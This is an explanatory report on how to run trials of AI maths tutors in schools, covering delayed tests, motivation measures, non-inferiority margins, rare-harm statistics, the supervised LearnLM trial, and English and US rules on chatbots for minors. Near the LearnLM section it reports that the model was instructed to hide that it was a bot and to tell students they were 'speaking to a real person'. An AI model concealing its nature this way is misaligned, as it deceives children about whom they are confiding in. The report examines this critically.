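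The trial also needs a delayed test, because the best method of study can depend on when the test takes place. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had undergraduates read a passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. Those who reread it recalled more after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%). An AI tutor's clear explanation might have the same short-lived advantage as rereading. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), Adak, Hazra and colleagues found many evaluations of how well AI tutors teach, but much less evidence of how much people learn from them, and especially little on delayed tests and on transfer to new problems.

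A transfer task asks students to use what they have learned on a kind of problem they have not practised. The Turkish exam did not include one. A student who had memorised the steps for finding a parallel line could have repeated them on the exam with new numbers. A transfer task might instead give the coordinates of a shape's four corners and ask whether it is a parallelogram. The student needs the same fact, that parallel lines have equal slopes, but has to realise that it applies. Neither group should have practised such problems, because the task would favour a group that had.

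One trial that measured transfer had an encouraging result. Walker and colleagues report that 165 British students aged 13 to 15 chatted with either human tutors or Google's LearnLM, a model trained for teaching. The students with LearnLM did better on new topics. However, a human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages before the student saw it, which few schools could afford for every child.

Finally, the comparison group should practise for as long as the AI group. In a Brazilian trial by Barcaui (2025), undergraduates who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT did worse than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. But they had spent only 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the others, so the trial can't show whether they learned less from each hour or just put in fewer hours.

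A trial in lessons should give both groups equal time, which the timetable fixes anyway. Requiring equal time for homework could hide the harm, since students who finish early with AI may learn less because they stop sooner. A trial of a homework tutor should therefore give both groups the same assignments, let students stop when they are done, and record how long they take.

The older trials met some of these requirements. RAND's algebra and geometry trials ended with exams that students took without the tutor, and the software replaced ordinary lessons, as it did in Mindspark's Rajasthan trial. End-of-year exams also include some delay, since students may be tested in May on a topic they last saw in October. They include questions that weren't in the software, but the trials had no separate transfer task to test whether students could use a skill in a new setting.

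Most of these trials did not test students after they had stopped using the product. The North Carolina trial of ASSISTments, which followed students into eighth grade, is an exception. Some districts could add such a test at almost no cost. Hamilton County's students already take MAP every autumn, so their scores in the autumn after a trial would show how much of a gain or loss had lasted through the summer, provided the comparison students had not been given the tutor in the meantime.

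## Measuring harm to motivation, wellbeing and particular groups of students

A student who does well on an unassisted test may still have come to dislike mathematics or stopped asking teachers for help. Delayed tests and transfer tasks would not detect these changes either, so researchers have to measure them separately. They did so only occasionally in trials of older tutors.

### What the older trials asked about besides test scores

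Morgan and Ritter's 2002 report on the Oklahoma algebra trial reported that students with Cognitive Tutor were more confident in mathematics and more likely to think it useful outside school. The What Works Clearinghouse's 2007 review of that report considered the algebra exam and course grades but not the attitude results. The trial is better known from a later paper by Ritter, Kulikowich and colleagues (2007), *What evidence matters?*, for which the Clearinghouse lists only the exam as an outcome.

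The Virginia Beach evaluation, *The Effect of the Carnegie Algebra Tutor on Student Achievement and Attitude*, used a short version of the Fennema-Sherman scales, a questionnaire from the 1970s on confidence, anxiety and other attitudes to mathematics. Students in focus groups said their experience was mostly positive, although the estimated effect on their algebra scores was slightly negative.

RAND's plan for the geometry trial was more ambitious. According to the Institute of Education Sciences, the researchers intended to ask students about their confidence in mathematics, their attitudes and their career plans, and to record which courses they took. They found no significant difference in attitudes. Course-taking is a useful measure because students may tell a researcher that mathematics is fine and still drop it when they can.

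The plan understandably did not mention loneliness or trust in the software, since a student could hardly confide in a program that accepted only steps in a geometry problem. But even for academic learning, large trials rarely used more than one kind of test. In *An Interview Reflection on "Intelligent Tutoring Goes to School in the Big City"*, PAT's designers say that using several assessments in such trials "has not caught on".

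### Brookings's warning about AI in schools

In January 2026 the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently "overshadow its benefits". Its researchers had spent a year on a "premortem", an attempt to identify what could go wrong before it does. Brookings' *A new direction for students in an AI world* draws on interviews, focus groups and consultations with more than 500 people in 50 countries, and a review of over 400 studies. It also used a Delphi panel, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

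The central argument is that the risks and benefits differ in kind. AI can explain a topic well, but children who lose the habit of working through difficulties may be unable to benefit from good explanations. Brookings' *AI's future for students is in our hands* adds several social risks. A chatbot's friendly tone may lead children to trust it too much or rely on it emotionally. Students may see less reason to turn to teachers and classmates, and may doubt that a teacher's materials and feedback are the teacher's own. Fortune (2026) reported the emotional risk using Brookings' term, "artificial intimacy".

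The education researcher William Penuel (2026) reviewed the report in the National Education Policy Center's *NEPC Review*. He praised its breadth but objected that it does not systematically weigh the evidence. Interviews can show what teachers have noticed or fear, but not how the same children would have developed without AI. Brookings also had very little causal evidence to weigh. Walker and colleagues counted only three strong causal papers on social or emotional outcomes published by September 2025, and 11 by June 2026.

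Brookings also included unsupervised use outside school, which may continue whether or not a district buys an AI tutor. Current evidence can therefore neither confirm nor refute its overall verdict. The report's list of possible harms is more useful than the verdict to someone planning a trial. Penuel also found the report helpful for anticipating harms, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026).

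### How to measure each proposed harm

Researchers can measure most of these harms with established questionnaires or methods, although some need adapting for children:

| Possible harm | Measure | When | Mechanism to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less motivation | Interest and enjoyment questions from the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory | Start, middle and end of the year | The tutor does the satisfying part of the work |
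| Less confidence | Self-confidence scale of the Attitudes Toward Mathematics Inventory | Start of the year, and shortly before the final test | Students credit the tutor with their successes |
| Misplaced trust | Predicted score minus actual score | Prediction just after an unassisted test | Clear explanations make students think they have understood |
| Emotional reliance | Affective Dependence Scale, adapted to chatbots, and a children's loneliness scale | Start and end of the year, and after access stops | Talking to the tutor replaces talking to people |
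| Less contact with teachers and peers | Observation with the Classroom Assessment Scoring System | Several ordinary lessons in both groups | Students ask the tutor instead of a person |

The inventory in the second row has separate scales for self-confidence, value, enjoyment and motivation. Kasha (2015) used it to compare two ways of teaching functions to 56 college algebra students. Separate scales help because a tutor could make mathematics more enjoyable while convincing students that they can't do it alone.

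To measure misplaced trust, researchers can subtract students' actual scores from the scores they predicted. If students with the tutor overestimate their scores by 12 points on average and students without it by 5, the tutor has added 7 points of overconfidence. The comparison group is needed because students often overestimate their scores without AI. In the Turkish trial of GPT-4, even high-achieving students were overconfident, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

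Emotional reliance is harder to measure, partly because researchers have mostly tried the relevant scales on adults. In a 2025 trial by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. But the researchers randomised the type of conversation and whether people spoke or typed, not how much they used ChatGPT, so lonely people may have used it more. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the results can't show what would have happened without it.

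For contact with teachers and peers, the geometry trial offers a good model. Ikemoto and colleagues rated lessons on 18 aspects of teaching, including how students worked together and how the teacher helped them. To check that different observers gave similar ratings, they calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

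If two observers agree on 90% of ratings and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.80. In the geometry trial, kappa was between 0.80 and 0.85, which is high. Teachers in the typical tutor class organised group work in roughly 30% to 80% of classroom lessons, compared with fewer than 30% in the typical class taking the usual course. A course can therefore give 40% of class time to software and still have more group work than the usual course.

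Researchers should measure motivation before students get access to the tutor. *How Motivation Relates to Generative AI Use* (2026), a survey of Mexican high school students, found that students with different kinds of motivation used AI differently in mathematics and writing. With a starting measure, researchers can check whether the tutor harms students with little motivation more than others. They can also check whether the least motivated students skip the final questionnaire, which could make a harmful tutor look safe.

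Asking students how AI has affected them is much less informative than comparing groups in a randomised trial. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), 65% of the humanities and social science students surveyed said AI had increased their motivation to learn, and 13% said it had reduced it. To answer accurately, they would have had to know how motivated they would be without AI. In a randomised trial, students only have to report how motivated they are now, and researchers can compare the groups.

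### A Turkish trial in which motivation fell

Short studies often find that students enjoy using AI. Contractor and Reyes found that Middlebury College undergraduates who could use AI for their essay reported more enjoyment than those who could not. Walker and colleagues describe a study of 273 German ninth graders who worked on a physics problem with a chatbot, a series of increasingly detailed hints, or a page from a digital textbook. Enjoyment was higher with both the chatbot and the hints than with the textbook page, so the improvement did not require AI.

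The most troubling result comes from a trial that gave AI to teachers rather than students. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth (2026) randomly assigned teachers in a Turkish private school chain to get an AI teaching tool or carry on as usual. The analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12 at 14 schools. The tool, based on GPT-4o, could help with lesson planning, feedback and tests. According to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, the experiment lasted ten weeks in spring 2025, and the developers had adapted the tool to Turkey's national curriculum.

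Students' intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in a subject for its own sake, was 0.11 standard deviations lower when their teacher had the tool, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Students found the courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Average exam scores did not change significantly, so a trial that measured only achievement would have missed the drop in motivation.

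Walker and colleagues point out that nobody had told the students their teachers were using AI, so the students were less likely to be simply expressing disapproval of it. Sungu suspects that the materials had lost the teacher's personal voice. Pedro (2026), in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?*, is more convinced by another of the researchers' explanations, that teachers thought less deeply about their lessons. About two-thirds of the conversations with the AI were requests for materials such as exercises and exams, and the typical conversation had only two prompts.

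Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, so they can't tell which is right. The loss of motivation was larger among students whose teachers had used AI heavily before the trial. That might be because these teachers delegated more, but they may also have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

The trial did not give students a tutor, so it is not direct evidence about AI tutors. A tutor might have the opposite effect on motivation if it makes difficult work feel manageable. Walker and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence on how routine use of AI for learning affects students' social and emotional development. Some of the more encouraging results come from products designed to improve wellbeing. In one trial, 486 US undergraduates had either a wellbeing app or their usual support for six weeks. The app reduced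 loneliness and improved resilience, but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. These results may not apply to a mathematics tutor, which has a different purpose, or to twelve-year-olds, who may respond differently from undergraduates.

### Why "no significant harm" does not mean "no harm"

A trial that finds no significant effect of an AI tutor on motivation does not show that the tutor does no harm. If it did, the easiest way for a company to show that its product is safe would be to run a very small trial, because the wide confidence interval would almost always include zero.

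In a non-inferiority test, researchers assume that the product is unacceptably worse than the comparison unless the data show otherwise. They decide in advance on the largest loss they would accept, called the margin. They conclude that the product is no worse than the comparison, within that margin, only if every value in the confidence interval is better than that loss. For an outcome such as loneliness, where higher scores are worse, the whole interval must lie below the largest acceptable increase.

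Take a margin of −0.05 SD for motivation, an estimated effect of 0.00 SD and a standard error of 0.04. The 95% interval is

0.00 ± 1.96 × 0.04 = −0.08 to 0.08 SD

The interval includes losses larger than 0.05 SD, so the tutor fails the test even though the estimate is exactly zero. If the tutor really caused a loss of 0.05 SD, the estimate would be 0.05 ÷ 0.04, or 1.25, standard errors above the true effect. Chance would produce an estimate at least this favourable about 11% of the time, well above the usual limit of 2.5% for such a test.

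Even a standard error of 0.025 is too large, because a tutor would then pass only if its estimated effect were about zero or higher, and a tutor with no true effect will get an estimate below zero about half the time. To give such a tutor an 80% chance of passing, the trial needs a standard error of 0.05 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.018, which requires about five times as many schools as the original trial.

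The original trial would have passed with a margin of 0.10 SD, so researchers must choose the margin before they see the results. They should also be able to explain it to parents. With the five-point question above, a margin of 0.05 SD means accepting a loss equivalent to one student in 25 choosing an answer one point lower.

One null result can pass this kind of test while another fails. Over both years of the Khanmigo trial combined, the interval for mathematics scores ran from −0.01 to 0.13 SD, which would pass with a margin of 0.05. In the second trial of helpers for an AI reading platform, the interval ran from about −0.41 to 0.15 SD, which would fail with any sensible margin. These are only illustrations, because neither trial set such a margin in advance. Walker and colleagues describe a trial with 197 US college students in which feedback from AI and from a human educator produced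 "statistically equivalent learning gains". That is a stronger claim than "no significant difference", provided the researchers chose a strict enough margin.

A badly run non-inferiority trial can make a harmful product look safe. If students answer a questionnaire carelessly, the measured effect shrinks. With a reliability of 0.64 (the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between students), the measured effect in SD is √0.64, or 80%, of the true one. The measured effect also shrinks if the comparison group uses similar products. In the Turkish trial, teachers without the tool were free to use other AI, so the harm from relying on AI may have been larger than the trial's estimate.

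Low use has the same effect, because a tutor can't do much harm to students who rarely use it. Researchers should therefore report usage alongside any claim that the product is safe. They can also calculate the treatment-on-the-treated effect for each harm, although its wider interval will make the test harder to pass.

### Losses that an average can hide

If half the students lose 0.13 SD and the other half gain 0.09 SD, the average is a loss of only 0.02 SD, which almost no school trial could distinguish from zero. Something similar may have happened to exam scores in the Turkish trial. Kirschner reports in *Efficient ≠ Good* that students of lower-performing teachers lost 0.129 SD in achievement and 0.183 SD in confidence when their teacher had the AI tool. Students of stronger teachers showed no reliable sign of harm and perhaps a small gain.

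Kirschner's explanation is that stronger teachers were better able to judge and adapt what the AI produced. The result fits this explanation, but the researchers classified teachers by their students' earlier marks, according to FutureEd, so the "lower-performing" teachers may partly have been teachers with weaker students. The exams were also too easy for many students, so they may have missed losses among the strongest, who could lose some knowledge and still get full marks. Easy exams don't explain the lower confidence, though.

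Another trial found nearly the opposite. Walker and colleagues randomly assigned 900 human tutors in the United States to work with or without real-time suggestions from AI. They report that the students of lower-rated and less experienced tutors gained the most from the suggestions. The AI gave those tutors specific advice during a session, whereas the Turkish teachers mostly asked for finished materials. The two trials therefore don't show that AI generally harms the students of weaker teachers.

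Researchers also need to test whether the effect differs between groups. A significant loss in one group and a nonsignificant result in another don't show this, because the two estimates may be close together. Suppose the standard error is 0.04 SD for all students. If the groups are equal in size and contain different teachers, it is about 0.057 for each group, and for the difference between them it is

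√(0.057² + 0.057²) = 0.08 SD

That is twice the standard error for the average effect. To detect a difference in effect between two groups as reliably as an average effect of the same size, a trial needs about four times as many teachers.

The risk of false alarms grows quickly with the number of groups. Examining five possible harms in four groups of students takes 20 comparisons, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the comparisons are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each p-value has to be below .0025 instead of .05. Such corrections can change the conclusion. In a trial with 148 adults that Walker and colleagues describe, people seemed to engage more with feedback when they thought a human had written it, but the difference was no longer significant after correction.

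This protection also makes harm harder to detect. With the threshold of .0025, a trial needs almost twice as many schools to keep the same chance of detecting a real loss. A sensible compromise is to choose two or three harms and one or two groups in advance, apply the correction to those, and report everything else as something for the next trial to test. For instance, a large loss among students with disabilities would deserve a follow-up even if it missed the corrected threshold.

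Subgroup analysis can't show how a tutor affects students whom the trial left out. According to the What Works Clearinghouse, the Oklahoma trial included no students in special education, so it provides no direct evidence about them. An AI tutor might help a student with dyslexia by reading problems aloud, or discourage the same student with long written replies. To find out, researchers would have to include enough such students in a trial, which in most districts means recruiting them from many schools.

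### Naming the harms before the trial begins

The education researcher Yong Zhao argued in *What Works May Hurt* (2017) that studies of teaching methods should report side effects, as studies of medicines do. One of his examples is direct instruction, in which the teacher shows students exactly what to do. This can help children learn a procedure but make them less inclined to explore for themselves. The same feature may cause both the benefit and the harm, so a good test score doesn't make a side effect less likely.

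In *'Dark Logic'* (2015), a public health paper, Chris Bonell and colleagues proposed a way to look for such harms. Programme planners often draw a logic model, a diagram of the steps by which a programme should produce its benefits. A "dark logic model" shows how the programme could do damage. The team applied the idea to an English youth programme that was meant to reduce teenage pregnancy but appeared to increase it. One possible reason is that the programme brought together teenagers who were already at risk, and they influenced one another.

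An AI tutor might be intended to help students at once, so that they don't have to wait for the teacher. They would then spend less time stuck, solve more problems and learn more. The same immediate help could also cause harm. If students take their questions to the tutor, the teacher would hear fewer of them and be slower to notice who is confused or unhappy. Those students would then feel less supported and become less willing to ask anyone for help.

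Researchers can test each step by which a tutor might leave students feeling less supported. Observers can count how often students ask the teacher a question, and teachers can predict which students will struggle on the next test. Students can say in a questionnaire whether an adult at school would notice if they were having difficulty. If students feel less supported but ask teachers as many questions as before, a drop in questions is probably not the cause, and researchers should look for another. If students ask fewer questions but teachers' predictions stay accurate, the tutor's reports may be giving teachers the information they used to get from the questions.

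Bonell and colleagues also recommend consulting local people, who may know how a plan is likely to go wrong. Students are probably the best people to ask about an AI tutor, because they know what they and their friends already use chatbots for. Brookings's interviews could provide further hypotheses. But crises and dangerous replies are rare, so they need a different kind of monitoring.

The Khanmigo trial had no registered harm outcome, so if a later survey had found lower confidence, people could have objected that the researchers had gone looking for bad news. A company could raise the same objection to any harm that researchers name only after seeing the results. If the registered plan specifies how the tutor might cause harm, the measures, the margin and the groups, neither the company nor its critics can later choose a definition of harm that suits them.

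## Rare and serious harms that a trial is too small to detect

An ordinary school trial can use a questionnaire to measure whether students with an AI tutor have become less confident on average, but it is too small to detect a serious harm that affects one child in ten thousand. For example, a child might tell the tutor about abuse at home, and the tutor might ignore this and continue a lesson on fractions.

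### Why prewritten hints carried so little risk

PAT could display only prewritten messages, so a dangerous reply was almost impossible. If a student had typed something desperate into the table of truck rental costs, the program would have treated it as a wrong entry. That would not have helped, but few students would have expected a sympathetic reply.

Nobody can check a generative AI tutor's replies in advance. Instructions and filters make dangerous replies much rarer but can't rule them out, partly because the danger may build up over a long conversation. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from a US children's advocacy group, argues that children who start with schoolwork and drift to personal topics are more likely to treat the replies as advice from a trusted friend. The group was campaigning for a new law, but this drift is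 plausible with a generative tutor, and it could not have happened with PAT.

Four kinds of event matter most:

| Event | Example | Why adults may not hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | The tutor helps a student plan an extreme diet | The student wanted the advice |
| Sexual content | The tutor joins in a sexual role play | The student is embarrassed |
| Mishandled disclosure | A student mentions self-harm or abuse, and the tutor changes the subject or promises secrecy | The reply contains nothing offensive |
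| Privacy breach | One student can read another's conversations | Neither student reports it |

Only the privacy breach was a realistic danger with the older software, which also kept student records.

### The rule of three

Suppose a trial gives the tutor to n students and none of them has a serious event. The true rate could still be above zero. If each student has the same independent probability p of an event, the chance that nobody has one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

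(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table shows how many children the same rate would affect if a million used the product:

| Students with the tutor, none with an event | Upper bound on the rate | Children affected among a million users |
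|---|---|---|
| 165 | 1.8% | 18,000 |
| 1,525 | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate may well be far below the bound, or zero. But if a tutor seriously harms 1 student in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 165 students has less than a 2% chance of including a case. With 1,525 students the chance is about 14%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, researchers would need to give the tutor to about 30,000 students and find no cases. That is more students than RAND's algebra trial had in both groups combined.

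The rule also assumes that researchers notice every event. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n. And the bound covers only the length of the trial, so seven weeks without a recorded event can't rule out a problem that appears after months of daily use.

### When the harm also happens without the tutor

Some students harm themselves in any large group of teenagers, with or without an AI tutor. Researchers who want to know whether the tutor adds to that number have to compare two groups, and this takes far more students. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is roughly

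n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups, and 7.84 is the square of the 2.8 in the formula for the minimum detectable effect. Suppose 1% of students have a crisis during the year anyway and the tutor raises this to 1.01%, an extra 1 in 10,000. The trial would need about 15.6 million students in each group, even with students assigned one by one. If the tutor doubled the rate to 2%, about 2,300 in each group would be enough.

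A school trial can therefore detect a disaster but not a small increase in a harm that already exists. For small increases, researchers have to examine individual cases and judge whether the tutor's replies plausibly contributed to the harm. They can often do this from a transcript, although it can't show what the student would have done without the tutor.

### The LearnLM trial in five British schools

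Safety was one of the main questions in the British trial of LearnLM, which Google ran with the mathematics platform Eedi in May and June 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports that 165 students aged 13 to 15 took part, all from classes that already used Eedi for an hour a week. Whenever a student got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered help. For 91 randomly chosen students, this help was a prewritten hint about the likely mistake.

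The other 74 students chatted with a tutor. For each session, the platform randomly chose whether a human tutor wrote the messages alone or supervised LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the mistake, and instructions to ask guiding questions without revealing the solution.

The 17 human tutors, all qualified teachers, checked every message before the student saw it. LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors approved 76.4% of them with no changes or only one or two characters changed, usually to remove an emoji. Tutors most often edited messages because of pace, as LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had understood the point and wanted to leave.

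The students then tried the same question again and, if they continued that day, moved on to a new topic. After adjustment for earlier performance, these shares answered correctly:

| Type of help | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 percentage points on the next topic (95% interval −1.4 to 12.4), so the two may have been equally good. Its lead over the hints was clearer, at 10.1 points (4.6 to 15.4). The trial can't show whether either advantage lasted, because the new question came on the same day and most students had both kinds of session.

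After the trial, tutors reviewed the 926 LearnLM drafts they had edited or rewritten and found five factual errors but no harmful content. In one error, LearnLM wrote that a student had answered "certain" when the student had answered "impossible". Another draft contained a stray word of Chinese. The review did not cover the 2,691 drafts that tutors had sent unchanged, so it could not find any errors in them.

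### Why the safety result applies to a supervised tutor

The trial showed that LearnLM was safe when a qualified teacher read every message first. This finding does not apply to a school that uses the model without that check.

The drafts offer some evidence about LearnLM by itself, because it wrote them before a tutor intervened. But each new draft followed messages that a tutor had already checked and, where necessary, corrected. Without the tutor, an awkward reply could have annoyed a student, the student's answer could have led to a worse reply, and the conversation could have developed in ways that never occurred in the trial.

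The number of students was also very small for a claim about safety. At most 74 of the 165 had a session with LearnLM, so the upper bound on a student's risk of a serious event is about 4%, rather than the 1.8% that all 165 would give. Eedi's *AI in Education #7* reports no safeguarding issues in "over 3,000 conversations", but the trial's figure of 3,617 counts messages. With no events, the 467 LearnLM sessions in the main analysis give an upper bound of 0.6% per conversation, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 conversations.

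Students may also have behaved differently because they thought a person was there. They had agreed to take part knowing that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same whether or not they did. LearnLM was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot, and a sample reply for rude students said they were "speaking to a real person". This was at least partly true, because a human tutor supervised LearnLM. Students who know they are alone with a machine might be ruder or confide more.

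Eedi calls this a small first study and has planned a larger one with 1,200 students. It wants to move from checking every message to letting the AI work alone, with software that alerts a human moderator when a conversation goes wrong. Such a system would produce many false alarms. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations needs a human, and the software flags 95% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, moderators would receive 95 genuine alerts and almost 10,000 false ones, and would not see the other five conversations that needed them.

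### Recording events and deciding when to stop

Medical researchers record adverse events, meaning anything harmful that happens during a trial, whether or not the treatment seems to have caused it. A school trial can do the same, using one list of events for both groups. The list should include crises that seem unrelated to the tutor, since the people running the trial may be wrong about what is related.

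Researchers also have to look for harms in the same way in both groups. Suppose 20 students in each group are at risk of self-harm, and school staff notice five in each. If the tutor's alerts reveal another eight, the tutor group will appear to have 13 cases and the comparison group five, even though the tutor harmed nobody and may have helped eight students get attention. Researchers should therefore compare the groups using a source that covers everyone, such as school counsellors' records or a confidential survey, and report the alerts separately.

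A trial also needs rules, set in advance, for when researchers would pause or end it. A single event can be enough. If the tutor encourages a student to self-harm, the school should be able to switch it off that day, without waiting for a statistical test. Slower harms, such as falling attendance, do need a test, but repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If the tutor has no effect, researchers who check the results five times and stop at the first p-value below .05 have about a 14% chance of stopping by mistake. Medical trials usually address this with stricter thresholds for early checks and a monitoring committee that is independent of the company. For a children's product, the threshold for harm should not be as strict as the one for benefit, because missing a real harm is worse than pausing unnecessarily.

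### Consent and private conversations

US federal rules for research with children generally require a parent's permission and the agreement of any child old enough to give it. The rules exempt some studies of normal teaching practices, but a chatbot that can discuss anything does not yet seem like a normal practice. In the LearnLM trial, each student gave informed consent. A research ethics committee at Google DeepMind reviewed the plan, though a district might prefer a committee with no connection to the product.

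Parents and students need to know what happens if a child tells the tutor about self-harm or abuse. Researchers can't promise secrecy, because someone may have to act, and they can't promise to tell the parents first, because a parent may be the abuser. Asking for parents' permission may also keep the most vulnerable children out of the trial, if their parents are the least likely to return the form. The trial would then be safer to run but less informative about the children at greatest risk.

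Researchers need to keep the full text of each conversation for safety checks, because a label such as "off topic" could hide a disclosure that the tutor mishandled. They could let a small, trained team read the text, store it separately from names and test scores, and delete it on a fixed date unless it concerns an incident.

That team should read a random sample of conversations as well as those flagged by software, because reading only the flagged ones would leave out any problems the software missed. The rule of three works here too. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no serious problem, the upper bound on the rate of serious problems is 1 in 1,000 conversations, provided the readers would have recognised one.

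### Testing with simulated students

Before any child uses the tutor, developers can have another language model play the student. The simulated student might work on equations for twenty messages and then mention not wanting to be alive. Miami's staff did a less systematic version of this when they posed as teenage hackers.

Simulation lets developers test rare situations many times. Suppose 1 student in 1,000 discloses something serious and the tutor mishandles one disclosure in ten, so 1 student in 10,000 is affected. A trial would need tens of thousands of students to study this. But if developers simulate 300 disclosures and the tutor handles all of them well, the upper bound on the share it mishandles is 1%. At the assumed rate of disclosure, the upper bound on the share of students affected is then 1 in 100,000.

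This figure is reassuring only if the simulated students are enough like real ones. A fourteen-year-old may hint at abuse, joke about it or misspell the word a filter is set to catch. School counsellors can supply realistic examples and judge the replies, but simulations can't show how a child would react to those replies. Developers can find failures cheaply this way, and can rerun the simulations whenever the product changes.

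### What drug safety monitoring offers as a model

Medicine has dealt with harms of about 1 in 10,000 before. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, went on sale in the United States in 1998. In the trials before approval, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with one of about 4,600 who received a placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. Within a year of approval, reports to a national monitoring system suggested that the vaccine was causing blockages, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 1999. Later estimates of the risk were around 1 in 10,000. The makers of the next two vaccines against the virus each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

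Schools could copy the combination of a trial before release and a reporting system afterwards. But the vaccine reporting system worked because doctors recognised a bowel blockage and knew to ask about recent vaccines, whereas nobody routinely asks a distressed teenager about mathematics software. Drug companies must also by law report serious adverse events to a regulator, and most makers of school software have no similar duty.

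An AI tutor gives every student different replies, whereas a vaccine's contents don't depend on what the patient says. Developers can also change the tutor overnight. In other ways, AI tutors are easier to monitor than drugs. The software can record exactly what each student received, and developers can replay a dangerous conversation hundreds of times to see how often the failure recurs.

### England's standards for AI in schools

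England's Department for Education published product safety standards for schools, *Generative AI* (2025), and extended them in January 2026. They are guidance for suppliers and schools, although they refer to laws that do bind them. Many of the expectations in *Generative AI* concern the events that trials miss:

| Area | What a product should do |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Block harmful content throughout a conversation, including misspellings and other languages |
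| Records and alerts | Log prompts and replies, and alert staff to possible safeguarding issues |
| Distress | Look for signs such as mentions of self-harm or a jump in night-time use, and direct the student to human help |
| Personal data | Assess the privacy risks throughout the product's life and store only what is necessary |
| New versions | Test them for safety before release |
| Complaints | Have a formal procedure for raising and resolving safety problems |

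A supplier must also have the contact details of the school's safeguarding lead before the product goes live. To address slower harms, the standards say a tutor should show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt, avoid a name or character that suggests it is a person, and enforce time limits. LearnLM's human name and its instruction to hide that it was a bot would not fit these rules in an unsupervised product.

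The weakness of the standards is that they rarely specify how well a product must perform. Filters must work "effectively and reliably", but the standards set no maximum failure rate, and "sufficient" testing could mean thirty simulated disclosures or thirty thousand. Suppliers should support their claims with robust evidence, which need not come from a randomised trial.

### US rules on chatbots for minors

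Most US rules come from the states because Congress has done little to regulate AI, Levy (2026) reported in October in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. In June, the House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee has since advanced four competing bills that also address AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. By July, 12 states had their own chatbot safety laws, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

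California's new Adam's Law comes closest to a system of safety monitoring. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, even if companionship is not their purpose. An AI tutor that remembers students and chats about anything might therefore be covered. The law exempts colleges that offer a chatbot solely for education, but the text that CalMatters (2026) publishes has no such exemption for schools.

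From July 2027, companies that let children use these chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed version. They must have a protocol for suicidal users and a way for outsiders to report incidents. If a child seems in imminent danger, the company must either connect the child directly to a crisis line or notify a linked parent, unless notifying the parent could seriously harm the child. After certain incidents, the company must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, so a research team in California could not delete every transcript. An independent auditor must check compliance by 2029 and every two years after that.

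New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bans twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour with under-18s, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. LaCasse reports that Governor Kathy Hochul shared a letter at the signing from a mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide. Hochul said he had told a chatbot, but not his parents, about his intentions. A case like this shows how serious a mishandled disclosure can be, but not how often disclosures are mishandled.

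New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits chatbots from flattering a minor, claiming to be human, or implying that they have a professional relationship with the user. It defines chatbots so broadly that it probably covers most AI tutors, and a tutor that introduces itself as "your tutor" might break the last rule. The Business Council, a business group, objected to an earlier version in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, warning that the bill would cover educational tools.

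Chatbots for research or technical assistance are exempt if they can't respond on other topics. An algebra tutor might qualify, but a tutor that can discuss only algebra can't respond properly to a student who mentions self-harm, unless the developer adds an alert to a human outside the conversation.

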